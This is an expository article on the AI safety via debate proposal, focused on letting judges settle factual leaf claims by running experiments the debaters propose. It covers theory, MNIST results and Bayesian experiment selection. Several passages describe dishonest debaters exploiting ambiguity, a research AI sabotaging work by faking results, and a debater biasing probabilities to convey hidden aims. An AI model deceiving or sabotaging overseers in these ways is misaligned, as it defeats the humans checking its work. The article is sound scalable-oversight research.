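# Settling factual disputes in AI debate by running experiments the debaters propose

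## What is being proposed, and why would a judge need it?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for their supervisors to answer alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for rival answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner. Some disputes depend on a fact about the world that the judge can't learn from any argument. One proposed remedy is to let the debaters name experiments whose results would differ according to which claim is true, and to have the judge or a trusted system run one or more of them.

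In the basic game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from helping the other fool the judge. The system trains by playing many such games, typically against a copy of itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go. People do not have to judge every game, because a separate model can learn to predict their verdicts.

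Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater with a false answer has to support it with further statements, and that support must contain a flaw somewhere. The honest opponent needs to find only one flaw and can keep pressing on it until the judge sees it. If debates do go this way, telling the truth is the best way to win.

Irving and colleagues left the claim for experiments to test, and the results so far are mixed. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat one-sided advice only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that nobody has a good solution to "obfuscated arguments", which are so long and complicated that neither debater can find the flaw in them. He added that current models' back-and-forth reasoning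 breaks down after a few turns.

### How an argument narrows to one claim

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday destination. One debater answers "Alaska" and the other "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who could never have compared every destination in the world now only has to settle a small question about passport processing. The debaters have followed a single path through all the possible arguments, skipping the beaches, the weather in February and the case for Hawaii. The judge can still infer something about the arguments they skipped, because a strong opponent would have attacked the answer where it was weakest.

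Their arithmetic example is more exact. A debater claims that a certain number of primes lie below one million. An opponent who doubts the figure asks for the count in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and the opponent points to it. After about twenty halvings, the two disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method in its proofs. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that location.

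The disputed number is a leaf claim, a claim that the debaters do not break down any further, so the judge must check it directly. Many leaf claims are easy to check. In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving described a debate about quantum computers in which a liar might misdefine a technical term. The opponent would point to the Wikipedia entry, and the judge would settle the debate by reading it. Checking a subtler lie about an algorithm might require a bit of algebra, which the judge could work through or give to a computer.

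### Claims that more talk cannot settle

Arithmetic and encyclopedias can settle only a limited range of disputes. Irving and colleagues remark that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin, since the judge can see nothing that contradicts either claim. The remark is part of their discussion of questions too big to show a judge whole, such as one about a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky. They propose letting debaters reveal small pieces of the picture, provided that the debaters cannot falsify what they reveal.

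They built a game for human players based on this rule. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see, and each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. A single pixel is almost no evidence of which animal is in the photograph. But the honest player can say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and the liar then has to claim it is something else, such as a blade of grass. The argument narrows until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel. Lying proved extremely difficult in informal play. A player who could expose a false statement about a pixel but doesn't has in effect admitted that the statement is true, so the threat of a check can settle much of the dispute without a pixel being revealed.

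The pixel already exists and only has to be revealed, but other facts are harder to produce. Irving gave the Future of Life Institute the example of a system that has studied past weather and has a feeling that it will rain tomorrow. The feeling may be well founded, but it comes with no chain of reasons for an opponent to attack. *Debate update*, a 2020 post on the later OpenAI work, suggests more generally that there are broadly two ways to know things, reasoning step by step and learning from data, and that debate concentrates on verifying the step-by-step kind.

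Irving did have an answer for one statistical question, the average height of people. Two debaters could argue about it at length by dividing the world into halves, then quarters, and so on. Instead, the judge could measure one person chosen at random and penalise each debater by the squared difference between its claim and that person's height. If the true average is $\mu$ and a debater claims $c$, its expected penalty is $\sigma^2 + (c-\mu)^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of heights in the population. No debater can change $\sigma^2$, so each does best by naming the true average at once. Irving presented this as a way to keep debates short, but the judge has in effect run a very small experiment. The method works better as a training incentive than as a way to settle a single debate. If the average is 1.6 metres and the rival claims are 1.6 and 1.7, a judge who happens to pick a tall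 person will reward the wrong side. That luck averages out over thousands of training games, but not for someone who wants to act on the outcome of one debate.

The OpenAI team that tested debate with human players in late 2019 deliberately avoided facts of this kind. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that they took their questions from a book of physics puzzles, including one about slinkies. Videos showed beyond doubt what the toy does, but nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation. They decided to avoid questions where a debater's best case would be "I don't know why this is the case but I have empirical evidence".

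That was sensible for a team studying argument, though it set aside a large share of what people would want to ask an advanced AI system. An experiment might even have helped with a puzzle the team kept. Barnes, playing both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther, built a dishonest argument from Bernoulli's principle that the honest side felt sure was wrong and could not fault. A tank with two pipes in it would have given the judge something to go on without anybody finding the flaw. (Real pipes lose energy to friction, which the idealised puzzle ignores, so the test would have needed some care.)

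### A dispute about a drop in accuracy

Suppose a team retrains a model that sorts text into categories, and its accuracy on a fixed test falls. The team has made two changes since the previous version, adding new training data and altering the preprocessing code, which cleans up text before the model receives it. Debater A blames the data and Debater B blames the preprocessing.

Debater A can show the judge mislabelled items in the new data, and debater B can show a line in the new preprocessing code that throws away punctuation. This evidence is genuine, but it barely helps the judge decide between them, because the team made both changes together and has no record of a run with only one of them. So A proposes retraining the model without the new data but with the new preprocessing, and B proposes retraining it with the new data but with the old preprocessing. Each predicts that accuracy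 will recover in their own rerun and stay low in the other's.

Written out as a procedure, the proposal runs as follows.

1. The debaters argue until they reach a leaf claim about the world, and each states its own version of it.
2. Each debater may propose experiments. A proposed experiment includes the procedure, the cost and what each side predicts.
3. The opponent confirms or corrects the prediction made on its behalf. Both sides then say what every possible result would mean for them, which is their advance commitment.
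4. The judge, or a rule that the designers wrote beforehand, chooses an experiment that fits the budget, the limit on the number or total cost of checks in one debate.
5. An executor, meaning a person or trusted system with no stake in the debate, runs the experiment and reports the result.
6. The judge reads the result against the commitments and decides the leaf claim. If the result fits neither side, the judge can order another experiment or leave the question open.
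7. The debater who wins the leaf claim wins the debate and takes the reward, and the other loses as much.

The debaters have to make their commitments before the run because they could otherwise adjust their claims to fit the result. Barnes and colleagues repeatedly saw dishonest debaters do something similar with phrases that had two meanings, such as "the iceberg's displacement", choosing whichever meaning suited the current challenge. If A's rerun brings accuracy only partway back, A can say that it never blamed the data for the whole drop, and B can say that it expected a partial recovery all along. Neither can do this if both have said in advance how they would interpret a partial recovery.

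Under the rules Barnes and colleagues used, whoever wins the final narrow round wins the entire debate, so a botched rerun of the experiment or a misread number would make a correct answer to the original question lose.

### Judge, executor and evidence

The judge can check a pixel or a Wikipedia entry directly. Retraining a model takes hardware and skill that the judge may lack, so the proposal gives that job to an executor. The judge still decides which result would count for whom, and who has won. The debaters should not run the experiment themselves, because they could misreport the result. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system doing research, much of it empirical, inside an AI company, and worry that it might sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. They propose training the system through debate,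 with people deciding only the last sub-problem. They assume that those people's judgments are reliable enough, and they do not think anyone can yet build a strong safety argument on the plan. If the last sub-problem is whether a rerun restored accuracy, and the only report of the rerun comes from the system under suspicion, then, as with the unrevealed coin, the judge cannot check the answer.

Running a new experiment also differs from citing existing evidence, which is what most debate research has studied. In a common set-up, the debaters quote from a long passage that they can read and the judge cannot. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that in such tests debate can beat consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, because the debaters point out the relevant evidence in the passage. But because both debaters know what is in the passage,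 they can choose the quotations that best serve their side. They cannot choose a new experiment by its result, because it has not been run yet, although they can still choose one by the result they expect.

For the same reason, an honest debater can lose. The honest player in the photograph game knows the colour of the pixel, but Debater A may sincerely believe that the data caused the drop, predict the experiment's result on that basis, and be wrong. This is fine for a judge who wants the right answer, but more of a problem for a training method meant to reward honesty, because the reward then goes partly to good forecasting.

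Nobody seems to have published this procedure as a complete protocol, or trained debaters under it. The nearest formal statement is the model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), which includes a set of experiments and uses the result of one to help set the rewards. Tests of debate with AI systems have mostly used questions whose answers are already known, so that researchers can tell whether the judge is rewarding the right side. An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* explains that it used code and logic puzzles because a program can check the answers. It lists research proposals and experimental plans among the harder cases that ultimately matter, where researchers could not have made that check. The other parts of the procedure have to come from outside the debate literature: statisticians' work on choosing experiments, philosophers'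 arguments about whether a single test can refute a claim, studies that psychologists have designed together with their opponents, and recent AI systems that propose and run experiments.

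## How far can a handful of checks take a judge?

In the photograph game, the threat of revealing a single pixel can deter false claims about many pixels at once. Say the player defending "cat" describes fifty pixels. The opponent can reveal only one, but a single false description loses the game. If the opponent reveals nothing, the judge can accept all fifty descriptions without having looked at any of the pixels. For this reason, Irving and colleagues did not think the one-pixel limit was serious. They thought the game was limited by its length and by whether the judge could follow it. They suggested that people could play the same game over a Wikipedia page, with only one word revealed.

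The judge can treat silence as a concession only because both players see the photograph. In the dispute about the drop in accuracy, neither debater knows beforehand what a rerun will show. A debater who doesn't ask for one may be conceding the point, or may just be unsure of the result. The judge therefore learns much more from a check on facts the debaters already know than from one on facts nobody knows yet, and nearly all debate theory is about facts the debaters know.

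### Narrowing a long computation to one step

The halving method that found the one disputed number in the count of primes works just as well on a simulation. If two debaters disagree about where a simulated planet will be after a million steps, twenty exchanges about its position halfway through the remaining steps narrow the disagreement to one step, which the judge calculates. A billion steps would take only thirty exchanges.

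*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the company Gensyn, is a working version for neural network training. It handles the case where a client pays two providers to run the same training job and gets back two different models. A referee compares short fingerprints of each provider's saved checkpoints to find the first training step where they differ, then the first operation within that step where they differ. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. If the providers save twenty checkpoints at each level of detail, they repeat less than 6% of the training to find the step.

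The difficulty was that two honest providers could get different results. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips add in different orders. A referee comparing exact fingerprints would then find a dispute between two providers who had both done the job properly. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that forces every chip to use the same order, which makes training or running a small Llama model take around 60% longer. A referee like this could confirm that somebody had carried out a rerun exactly as specified, but the judge in the accuracy dispute would still need the rerun.

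### What six pixels did for a weak judge

Irving and colleagues made the first measurements of debate in 2018, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network to name a digit from six of its inked pixels, chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. They then made this network the judge of a debate between two debaters who saw the whole image, one assigned to tell the truth and the other to lie. Each debater named a digit, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels in total, the judge's accuracy was 48.2% alone and 85.2% with debate.

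These pairs of figures are not quite comparable, because the network chose among ten digits when alone but between two in the debate. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong one of the ten. Accuracy with six pixels was then 74.4%. Comparing this with the network's 59.4% alone is fairer, and having opponents choose the pixels still added fifteen points. The rest of the rise came from making the liar commit to one lie and narrowing the judge's choice to two digits.

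The successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s. For example, a debater could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest debater could never show the judge the blank paper where an 8 would have had a line. The problem here was the kind of check available, and a few more inked pixels might not have helped much.

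Those debaters were search programs that tried thousands of continuations against the judge and exchanged no words. A transcript in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* illustrates how the same thing can happen with language models. A judge had to decide whether a program solved a contest problem. On its own, the judge worked through the three sample inputs and one trivial case, then approved the program. When a critic argued that the program broke a mathematical lower bound, the judge made up an input that neither debater had tried, traced the program through it by hand and reversed its verdict. This is a single transcript chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often critics have this effect.

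### Counting what the judge has to read

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined debate query complexity, an exact measure of the judge's effort. It applies to yes-or-no questions whose answer depends on $n$ bits of information. The debaters can see all $n$ bits and write messages of any length. The judge reads individual bits, either from the original information or from the messages. A question's debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits the judge must read for the honest debater to be able to win whatever the other debater does.

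To find an upper limit, they write the question as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. They call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that gate, a method known as cross-examination. If the circuit has $s$ gates, the judge needs to read at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. The logarithm is the length of Bob's message, since naming one gate out of $s$ takes that many bits. The other three are Alice's value for the gate and the gate's two inputs.

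Suppose a cellar stays dry if both of its old pumps run or both of its new pumps run. This gives three gates: "both old pumps run", "both new pumps run" and "at least one pair runs". Both old pumps are running and one new pump has failed, so the cellar is dry, but Alice says it floods. She therefore has to write 0 for the last gate. If she also writes 0 for the old pair, Bob points to that gate, and the judge checks the two old pumps and finds them running. If she writes 1 for the old pair, Bob points to the last gate, where her 0 contradicts that 1. Bob's message takes two bits, and the judge reads three more for the gate he picks (Alice's value for it and its two inputs), which makes five in all.

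Looking at the four pumps would have been quicker, so cross-examination saves nothing on a question this small. But for a circuit with a million gates, the limit is only 23 bits. Twenty of those are Bob's message and one is Alice's claim, so at most two come from the original information. If each piece of original information required an experiment, the judge would need at most two experiments for the million-gate circuit.

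Brown-Cohen and colleagues also showed that the judge can't do much better. Each bit the judge reads can send it to one of two places next, so a judge who reads $\ell$ bits has fewer than $2^\ell$ places it could ever look. If the answer can depend on any one of $n$ bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes at least $\log_2 n$ reads. If the judge can choose at random where to look and may be wrong up to a third of the time, this minimum falls by at most three reads.

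Their main theorem is that the questions a judge can settle by reading on the order of $\log n$ bits are exactly those in a class called PSPACE/poly. Roughly, these are the questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, given some fixed help for each size of input. Irving and colleagues had already shown that debate could settle such questions if the judge did a moderately long calculation at the end. In the new proof, Alice writes out that calculation for the judge, Bob points to a mistake in it, and the judge checks only that step.

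Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs only about 20 reads of a million-bit input, however complex the question. That figure may be somewhat low, because "on the order of $\log n$" can hide a multiplier. If the judge's calculation took a circuit of $n^2$ gates, the formula would give 43 reads, still a tiny fraction of the million bits.

The assumptions matter more than the multiplier. The result assumes that every bit is exact and that the judge reads it without error. It also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty gate. Finally, it assumes that everybody knows the circuit, meaning that they agree beforehand on how the facts determine the answer. In the accuracy dispute, nobody has a circuit that takes in the mislabelled items and the line of preprocessing code and outputs "the data caused the drop". The debaters might well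 agree on all the facts and still disagree about what follows from them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' open problems include debaters with limited computing power and judges whose workings nobody can inspect.

### A model in which the judge runs an experiment

Kovařík and Carey start from the judge's uncertainty and need no circuit. They assume a set of possible worlds, one of which is real, and a prior that gives the probability of each. The judge learns from an experiment that the real world belongs to some smaller group of these worlds. For example, if the model's accuracy recovers in a rerun, that might rule out every world in which the data was harmless.

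The debaters see the real world and the question, give their answers and argue. A rule the designers wrote beforehand then selects one experiment based on what the debaters said. The experiment's result and the dialogue determine the rewards, and the answer of the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome. The debate's error is the distance between that answer and the truth. Kovařík and Carey mention several extensions, including debaters with only partial knowledge of the world and experiments with dangerous side effects.

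The general model is too loose to prove much about, so Kovařík and Carey study a simple case called feature debate. A world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is about a quantity that depends on a few of them. In each round, each debater reveals the value of one feature. The judge can verify one feature per debate, and Kovařík and Carey assume that this is enough to keep both debaters truthful, for the same reason that one pixel is enough in the photograph game. After $N$ rounds, the judge estimates the quantity by averaging it over all the worlds consistent with the revealed features. A debater's score is the distance between its opponent's answer and this estimate, minus the distance between its own answer and the estimate.

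If the answer depends on $N$ features or fewer, $N$ rounds are enough for the debate to reach the true answer, because a debater can use its $N$ turns to reveal every relevant feature, whatever the opponent does. Kovařík and Carey also prove that this guarantee can't be extended in general. If the answer depends on $N+1$ features, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

In this model, $N$ limits how many arguments the judge will hear, because the debaters already know every feature and can reveal it without an experiment. When nobody knows a feature until an experiment has measured it, each relevant feature uses up part of the experimental budget, and $N$ limits the number of experiments instead. The same reasoning then applies, but with a much smaller $N$.

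### How one missing fact can ruin the answer

Kovařík and Carey prove their result by constructing questions on which debate goes wrong, and they think each has a counterpart in real debates. One construction is a conjunction, a claim that is true only if all of its parts are true. Suppose a machine works only if all three of its parts work, all three do work, and the debate lasts two rounds. The honest debater can show that two parts work, while its opponent uses its turns on something irrelevant, such as the colour of the paint. If the judge initially gave each part a 50% chance of working, it now gives the machine a 50% chance. If it initially gave each part a 1% chance, its estimate for the machine rises only from one in a million to one in a hundred, which leaves an error of 0.99. With a third round, the honest debater could show that the last part works and reduce the error to zero.

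The debaters' rewards make this worse because they depend on the judge's estimate, which the debaters can predict. Each does best by answering "1%" from the start. So the debate would end with both debaters agreeing on a badly wrong answer, and the judge would have no sign of the error.

The second construction uses exclusive or (XOR), where the answer depends on whether the number of true statements is odd or even. A lamp wired to three switches works this way, since flipping any switch turns it on or off. A judge who knows the positions of only two switches knows nothing about whether the lamp is on. If neither debater can reveal all three positions alone, both do best by answering "50%", which is an error of 50 percentage points whether the lamp is on or off.

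A judge with stronger expectations does no better. Suppose the lamp is on when an odd number of its three switches are up. The judge believes each switch is down 99% of the time, but all three are up. The judge's probability that the lamp is on starts at 3%, then moves to 98% after one switch is checked, 1% after two and 100% after three. Each check reverses the judge's answer and leaves it confident in the new one, so the debater who speaks last wins.

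Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this problem by repeating the debate with the speaking order reversed. If the judge ends at 0.3 in one order and 0.7 in the other, at least one of those answers must be at least 0.2 from the truth, even though a debater could give either without playing badly. The MNIST debates allow a similar comparison. With six pixels and a liar who had to commit to a digit, the honest debater won 87.4% of the time when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. Order mattered far more when the liar did not have to commit, with the honest debater winning 67.4% of the time when it moved first and 81.5% when it moved second.

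The third construction is stalling. A dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem, such as that somebody dropped a thermometer on the morning of a test, and the judge's confidence collapses. The honest debater can restore it by revealing an equally unlikely fact, perhaps that a technician tested the thermometer again at noon, but this uses up a turn. If the honest debater's own case needs three turns and the debate has four rounds, it has time to answer only one such objection. Kovařík and Carey note that some objections might take several replies each, in which case a single objection would be enough to keep the honest debater from finishing its case.

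### Conclusions that can survive a few errors

All these cases are bad because a single unrevealed feature can overturn the answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes this a rule of the game. It also drops the assumption that the opponent can always see where the mistake is, which brings its debaters closer to ones arguing about an experiment nobody has run.

Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the real share is at most a half, so at least a sixth of all the papers are ones she has misdescribed. Bob doesn't know which. He picks a paper at random from those she listed as supporting, and his chance of hitting a false one is

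$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac14 .$$

Eleven such picks would catch Alice with a probability of about 96%. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one wrong paper would reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the rule that Li and colleagues propose, Bob wins at once if he can show that her argument depends on so few facts.

The work still grows when arguments rest on further arguments. If Bob has a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false claim at each level, he has a 1 in 64 chance of following the falsehood through three levels, so the debaters have to repeat the whole debate many times. This is still much less work than checking all 99 claims at each of three levels, which would take about 970,000 checks. Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol could do much better without knowing something about how the human judgments at the bottom work.

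Their rule is hard to reconcile with settling a dispute by one decisive experiment, because an answer that depends on a single result is as sensitive as an answer can be. Li and colleagues think people should be very suspicious of such an argument when each step relies on fuzzy human judgment. The same suspicion should probably apply to a messy measurement, but it is less obvious that it should apply to a clean one.

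The judge may not need a second debater if the conclusion would still hold despite a few errors. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. They designed methods that let a judge check a single untrusted system by checking a random sample of the answers it relied on, provided that its output would stay the same if a small share of those answers were wrong.

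Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduced the work this takes by letting the judge return the AI system to an earlier state between questions, so that it can't adapt its answers. They tested the method on a classifier like the one from 2018, using a majority vote over as many as 67 million six-pixel views of a digit. The judge had to check only about 76 of the votes. They note that the judge could have settled a plain majority vote by sampling about as many views without help. The method is needed for longer calculations, which they have not yet tried.

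### Evidence that adds up

Feature debate also works well when every feature is a separate piece of evidence about the same question. Each piece then has a likelihood ratio, which is how probable it is if one side is right, divided by how probable it is if the other side is right. The judge multiplies the odds by this ratio. It is easier to use the logarithm of the odds, because the pieces then simply add. If $p_0$ is the judge's starting log-odds and $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, the judge ends at

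$$p_0 + v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n .$$

Suppose three pieces of evidence support a claim, with likelihood ratios of 8, 4 and 2, and two count against it, with ratios of 4 and 2 the other way. In base-2 logarithms, these are 3, 2 and 1 for the claim and 2 and 1 against it. The judge starts at even odds, or 0. After one round, in which each debater shows its best evidence, the judge is at $3 - 2 = 1$, or odds of 2 to 1. After two rounds it is at $5 - 3 = 2$, or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. All the evidence together would give 3, or 8 to 1, about 89%. The judge is therefore about nine percentage points off after two rounds, whereas it would still be at even odds if the answer were the XOR of the results.

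The order of speaking makes no difference here, and Kovařík and Carey show that both debaters have the same single best answer. If each side shows its strongest evidence first, the judge can also stop early. For example, if the losing debater's latest piece of evidence was worth 1 and two rounds are left, that debater can add at most 2, so the judge can stop if 2 wouldn't change the winner. Similarly, they found that when each feature can change the answer only by a limited amount, and later features matter less and less, the judge gets close to the truth well before hearing everything.

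The judge can add up pieces of evidence only if they are independent given which side is right, and this is easy to get wrong. Two reruns scored on the same faulty test set would agree with each other whether or not the data was to blame, so the judge shouldn't count them as two pieces of evidence. Kovařík and Carey's judge also makes no allowance for a debater having picked a feature to mislead.

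### When the outcome involves chance

Halving depends on each step having one right result, which many processes lack. Suppose a particle moves left or right at random, with equal chances, a thousand times, and a dishonest debater claims that it moved right every time. The opponent narrows the dispute to a single step, and the judge sees a normal move to the right. Every step would pass this check, though the whole path has a probability of 1 in $2^{1000}$. Irving and colleagues recognised this problem in 2018 and left it open. Fixing all the random numbers beforehand would give each step one right result again, but they doubted that real systems could learn to debate on those terms, especially about chaotic processes.

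*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a way to prevent debaters from choosing random outcomes. It uses an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can see. The oracle represents both human judgment and observations of the world, such as a sensor reading, so an experiment can count as a question to the oracle. The oracle is stochastic, meaning the same question can get a different answer each time it is asked.

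At each step Alice states the probability of an outcome, such as the particle moving right. She then asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for one too. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If either number is really random, so is the result, and neither debater can control it. The particle moves right if the result is no more than the probability Alice stated. To get a thousand moves to the right, she would have to state a probability near 1 nearly every time, and Bob can stop the debate at any of those steps. The judge then asks the oracle that one question many times and compares the frequency of the answers with Alice's stated probability.

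One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge shows the study to a number of people. Alice wins if close to 3/4 of them find a clear flaw, and otherwise Bob wins.

The required accuracy depends on how much small errors affect the final result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number $K$. If the probability of each oracle answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result should change by less than $K$ points. The number of questions the judge must ask grows with $K^2$, not with the length of the process. But for a process of $T$ steps, $K$ can be as large as roughly $T$, and the method saves effort only when $K$ is well below the square root of $T$.

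Even a small $K$ requires many samples. With $K = 1$, the judge in the published protocol compares Alice's figure with the oracle's to within 1/600, using about 20 million samples. The constants in such proofs tend to be loose, and the version that the researchers checked by computer uses different ones. But even by ordinary statistics, estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of 1/600 takes 90,000 repetitions. A judge could perhaps run a fast program that many times, but retraining a model 90,000 times is impractical.

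The judge's guarantee is also modest. When Alice's claim is true, she can win at least three debates in five, and when it is false, Bob can limit her to at most two in five. To be 95% sure of the right verdict, the judge would have to follow the majority of about 65 debates. The guarantee covers only an oracle whose answers vary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the case of an oracle that gives the same wrong answer every time, an error that repeating a test would never reveal.

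In September 2026, Holland, Zhu and Xue found a different gap in this protocol in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. The judge has to tolerate small errors in the probabilities, and a debater can use that tolerance to pursue its own aims. In their example, Alice correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but she also wants people to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She can shade each probability slightly toward that explanation and still win with a correct verdict, while her hints add up over the debate.

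The amount she can convey grows with the number of steps and with the square of the bias. For $K = 1$, Holland and colleagues prove that a bias of less than 1/2,400 at each step hardly affects her chance of winning. With a bias that small, she would need roughly several million steps to convey much, so short debates are probably safe from this trick. They propose letting Bob challenge a run of steps together, because averaging cancels chance errors but not errors that all lean the same way. A run of 256 steps is long enough to catch a bias of 1/2,400, but the judge then has to question the oracle about all 256.

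## Which of the proposed experiments should be run?

The judge has to choose an experiment before anyone knows its result. Suppose that debater A in the accuracy dispute, who blames the new training data, proposes two versions of the same test. Both retrain without the new data but with the new preprocessing code, and a result is positive if accuracy recovers. Rerun 1 trains a small copy of the model and uses 1 unit of the budget. Small copies are erratic, so the probability of a positive result is 0.7 if the data caused the drop and 0.4 if the preprocessing did. Rerun 2 trains the full model and uses 10 units, and the corresponding probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. The judge initially considers the two explanations equally likely.

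### What a result does to the odds

As in feature debate, the judge multiplies the odds on A by the likelihood ratio, which for a result $x$ is $P(x \mid A)/P(x \mid B)$. A positive result from Rerun 1 has a ratio of 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, which raises the judge's confidence in A from 50% to 64%. A negative result has a ratio of 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, which lowers it from 50% to 33%. For Rerun 2 the ratios are 19 and 1/19, so the judge ends at either 95% or 5%.

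Now suppose both debaters expect a test to come out positive with a probability of 0.8. The likelihood ratio is then 1 whether the result is positive (0.8/0.8) or negative (0.2/0.2), so the judge ends at even odds either way. The test is useless for this dispute, even if its result would interest somebody else. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) gives the general principle that measuring the information in an experiment amounts to measuring how much its likelihood ratio varies.

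The usual way to put a single number on this comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 proposed ranking experiments by how much uncertainty they can be expected to remove. The unit is the bit. A judge who gives A's claim a probability $p$ has

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of uncertainty, which is 1 at even odds and 0 when the judge is certain. If $p_x$ is the judge's probability after seeing result $x$, the expected information gain is

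$$H(p) - \sum_x P(x)\,H(p_x),$$

the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty afterwards.

At even odds, the judge starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Rerun 1 comes out positive 55% of the time, which leaves 0.946 bits, while a negative result leaves 0.918 bits. The average is 0.933, so the expected gain is about 0.067 bits. Rerun 2 leaves 0.286 bits after either result, a gain of about 0.71 bits, or 0.071 per unit of cost.

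### What different budgets can buy

The two reruns look almost equally good per unit of budget, but one is much better than the other for a judge who has ten units.

| Experiments | Cost | Expected gain (bits) | Chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun 1, once | 1 | 0.07 | 65% |
| Rerun 1, five times | 5 | 0.28 | 76% |
| Rerun 1, ten times | 10 | 0.47 | 84% |
| Rerun 2, once | 10 | 0.71 | 95% |
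| One of each | 11 | 0.73 | 95% |

With nine units or fewer, the judge can only repeat Rerun 1. With ten, Rerun 2 is clearly better.

Ten repeats of Rerun 1 give 0.47 bits, less than ten times the 0.067 bits from a single run, because the results partly duplicate each other. After several positive results, the judge already leans towards A and expects the next one to be positive too, so seeing it adds little. No number of runs can give more than one bit, because the judge began with only one bit of uncertainty. These figures assume independent runs, and small copies that all share a fault may give even less information.

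Ranking single runs by information per unit therefore overrates weak tests that use few units. If Rerun 2 took 11 units, the ranking would put Rerun 1 first, but using 11 units on repeats of Rerun 1 would still give the judge much less information than running Rerun 2 once. A judge with a fixed budget should compare the sets of experiments that fit within it.

### Choosing one test after another

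The judge need not plan every test at the start. Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments*, published in 1959 and reprinted in 1992, gave the classical theory of choosing each experiment in the light of earlier results. Its main quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If A is right, this is

$$D(A\|B) = \sum_x P(x \mid A)\,\log_2\frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)},$$

the average amount that one run adds to the logarithm of the odds on A. It measures how quickly repeated runs would rule out B's claim.

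The divergence for Rerun 1 is 0.265 bits if A is right and 0.277 bits if B is right. For Rerun 2, it is 3.82 bits in both cases. Unlike expected information gain, divergence has no upper limit, and ten independent runs give exactly ten times the divergence of one. By this measure, Rerun 2 is worth about fourteen runs of Rerun 1 but costs only ten times as much as one.

In his 1973 review, *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, Chernoff noted that when experiments differ in price, the quantity to compare is information per unit cost. Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, worked out what this implies for the total bill. If the judge will accept an error rate of $\delta$ and each run costs $c$, the expected total cost is approximately

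$$\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{D/c}$$

when $\delta$ is small. With two claims, the judge should therefore favour the test with the most divergence per unit. Suppose the judge wants to be 99.7% sure. Repeating Rerun 2 until one side is two results ahead achieves this for about 22 units on average, whereas Rerun 1 would take a little over 30.

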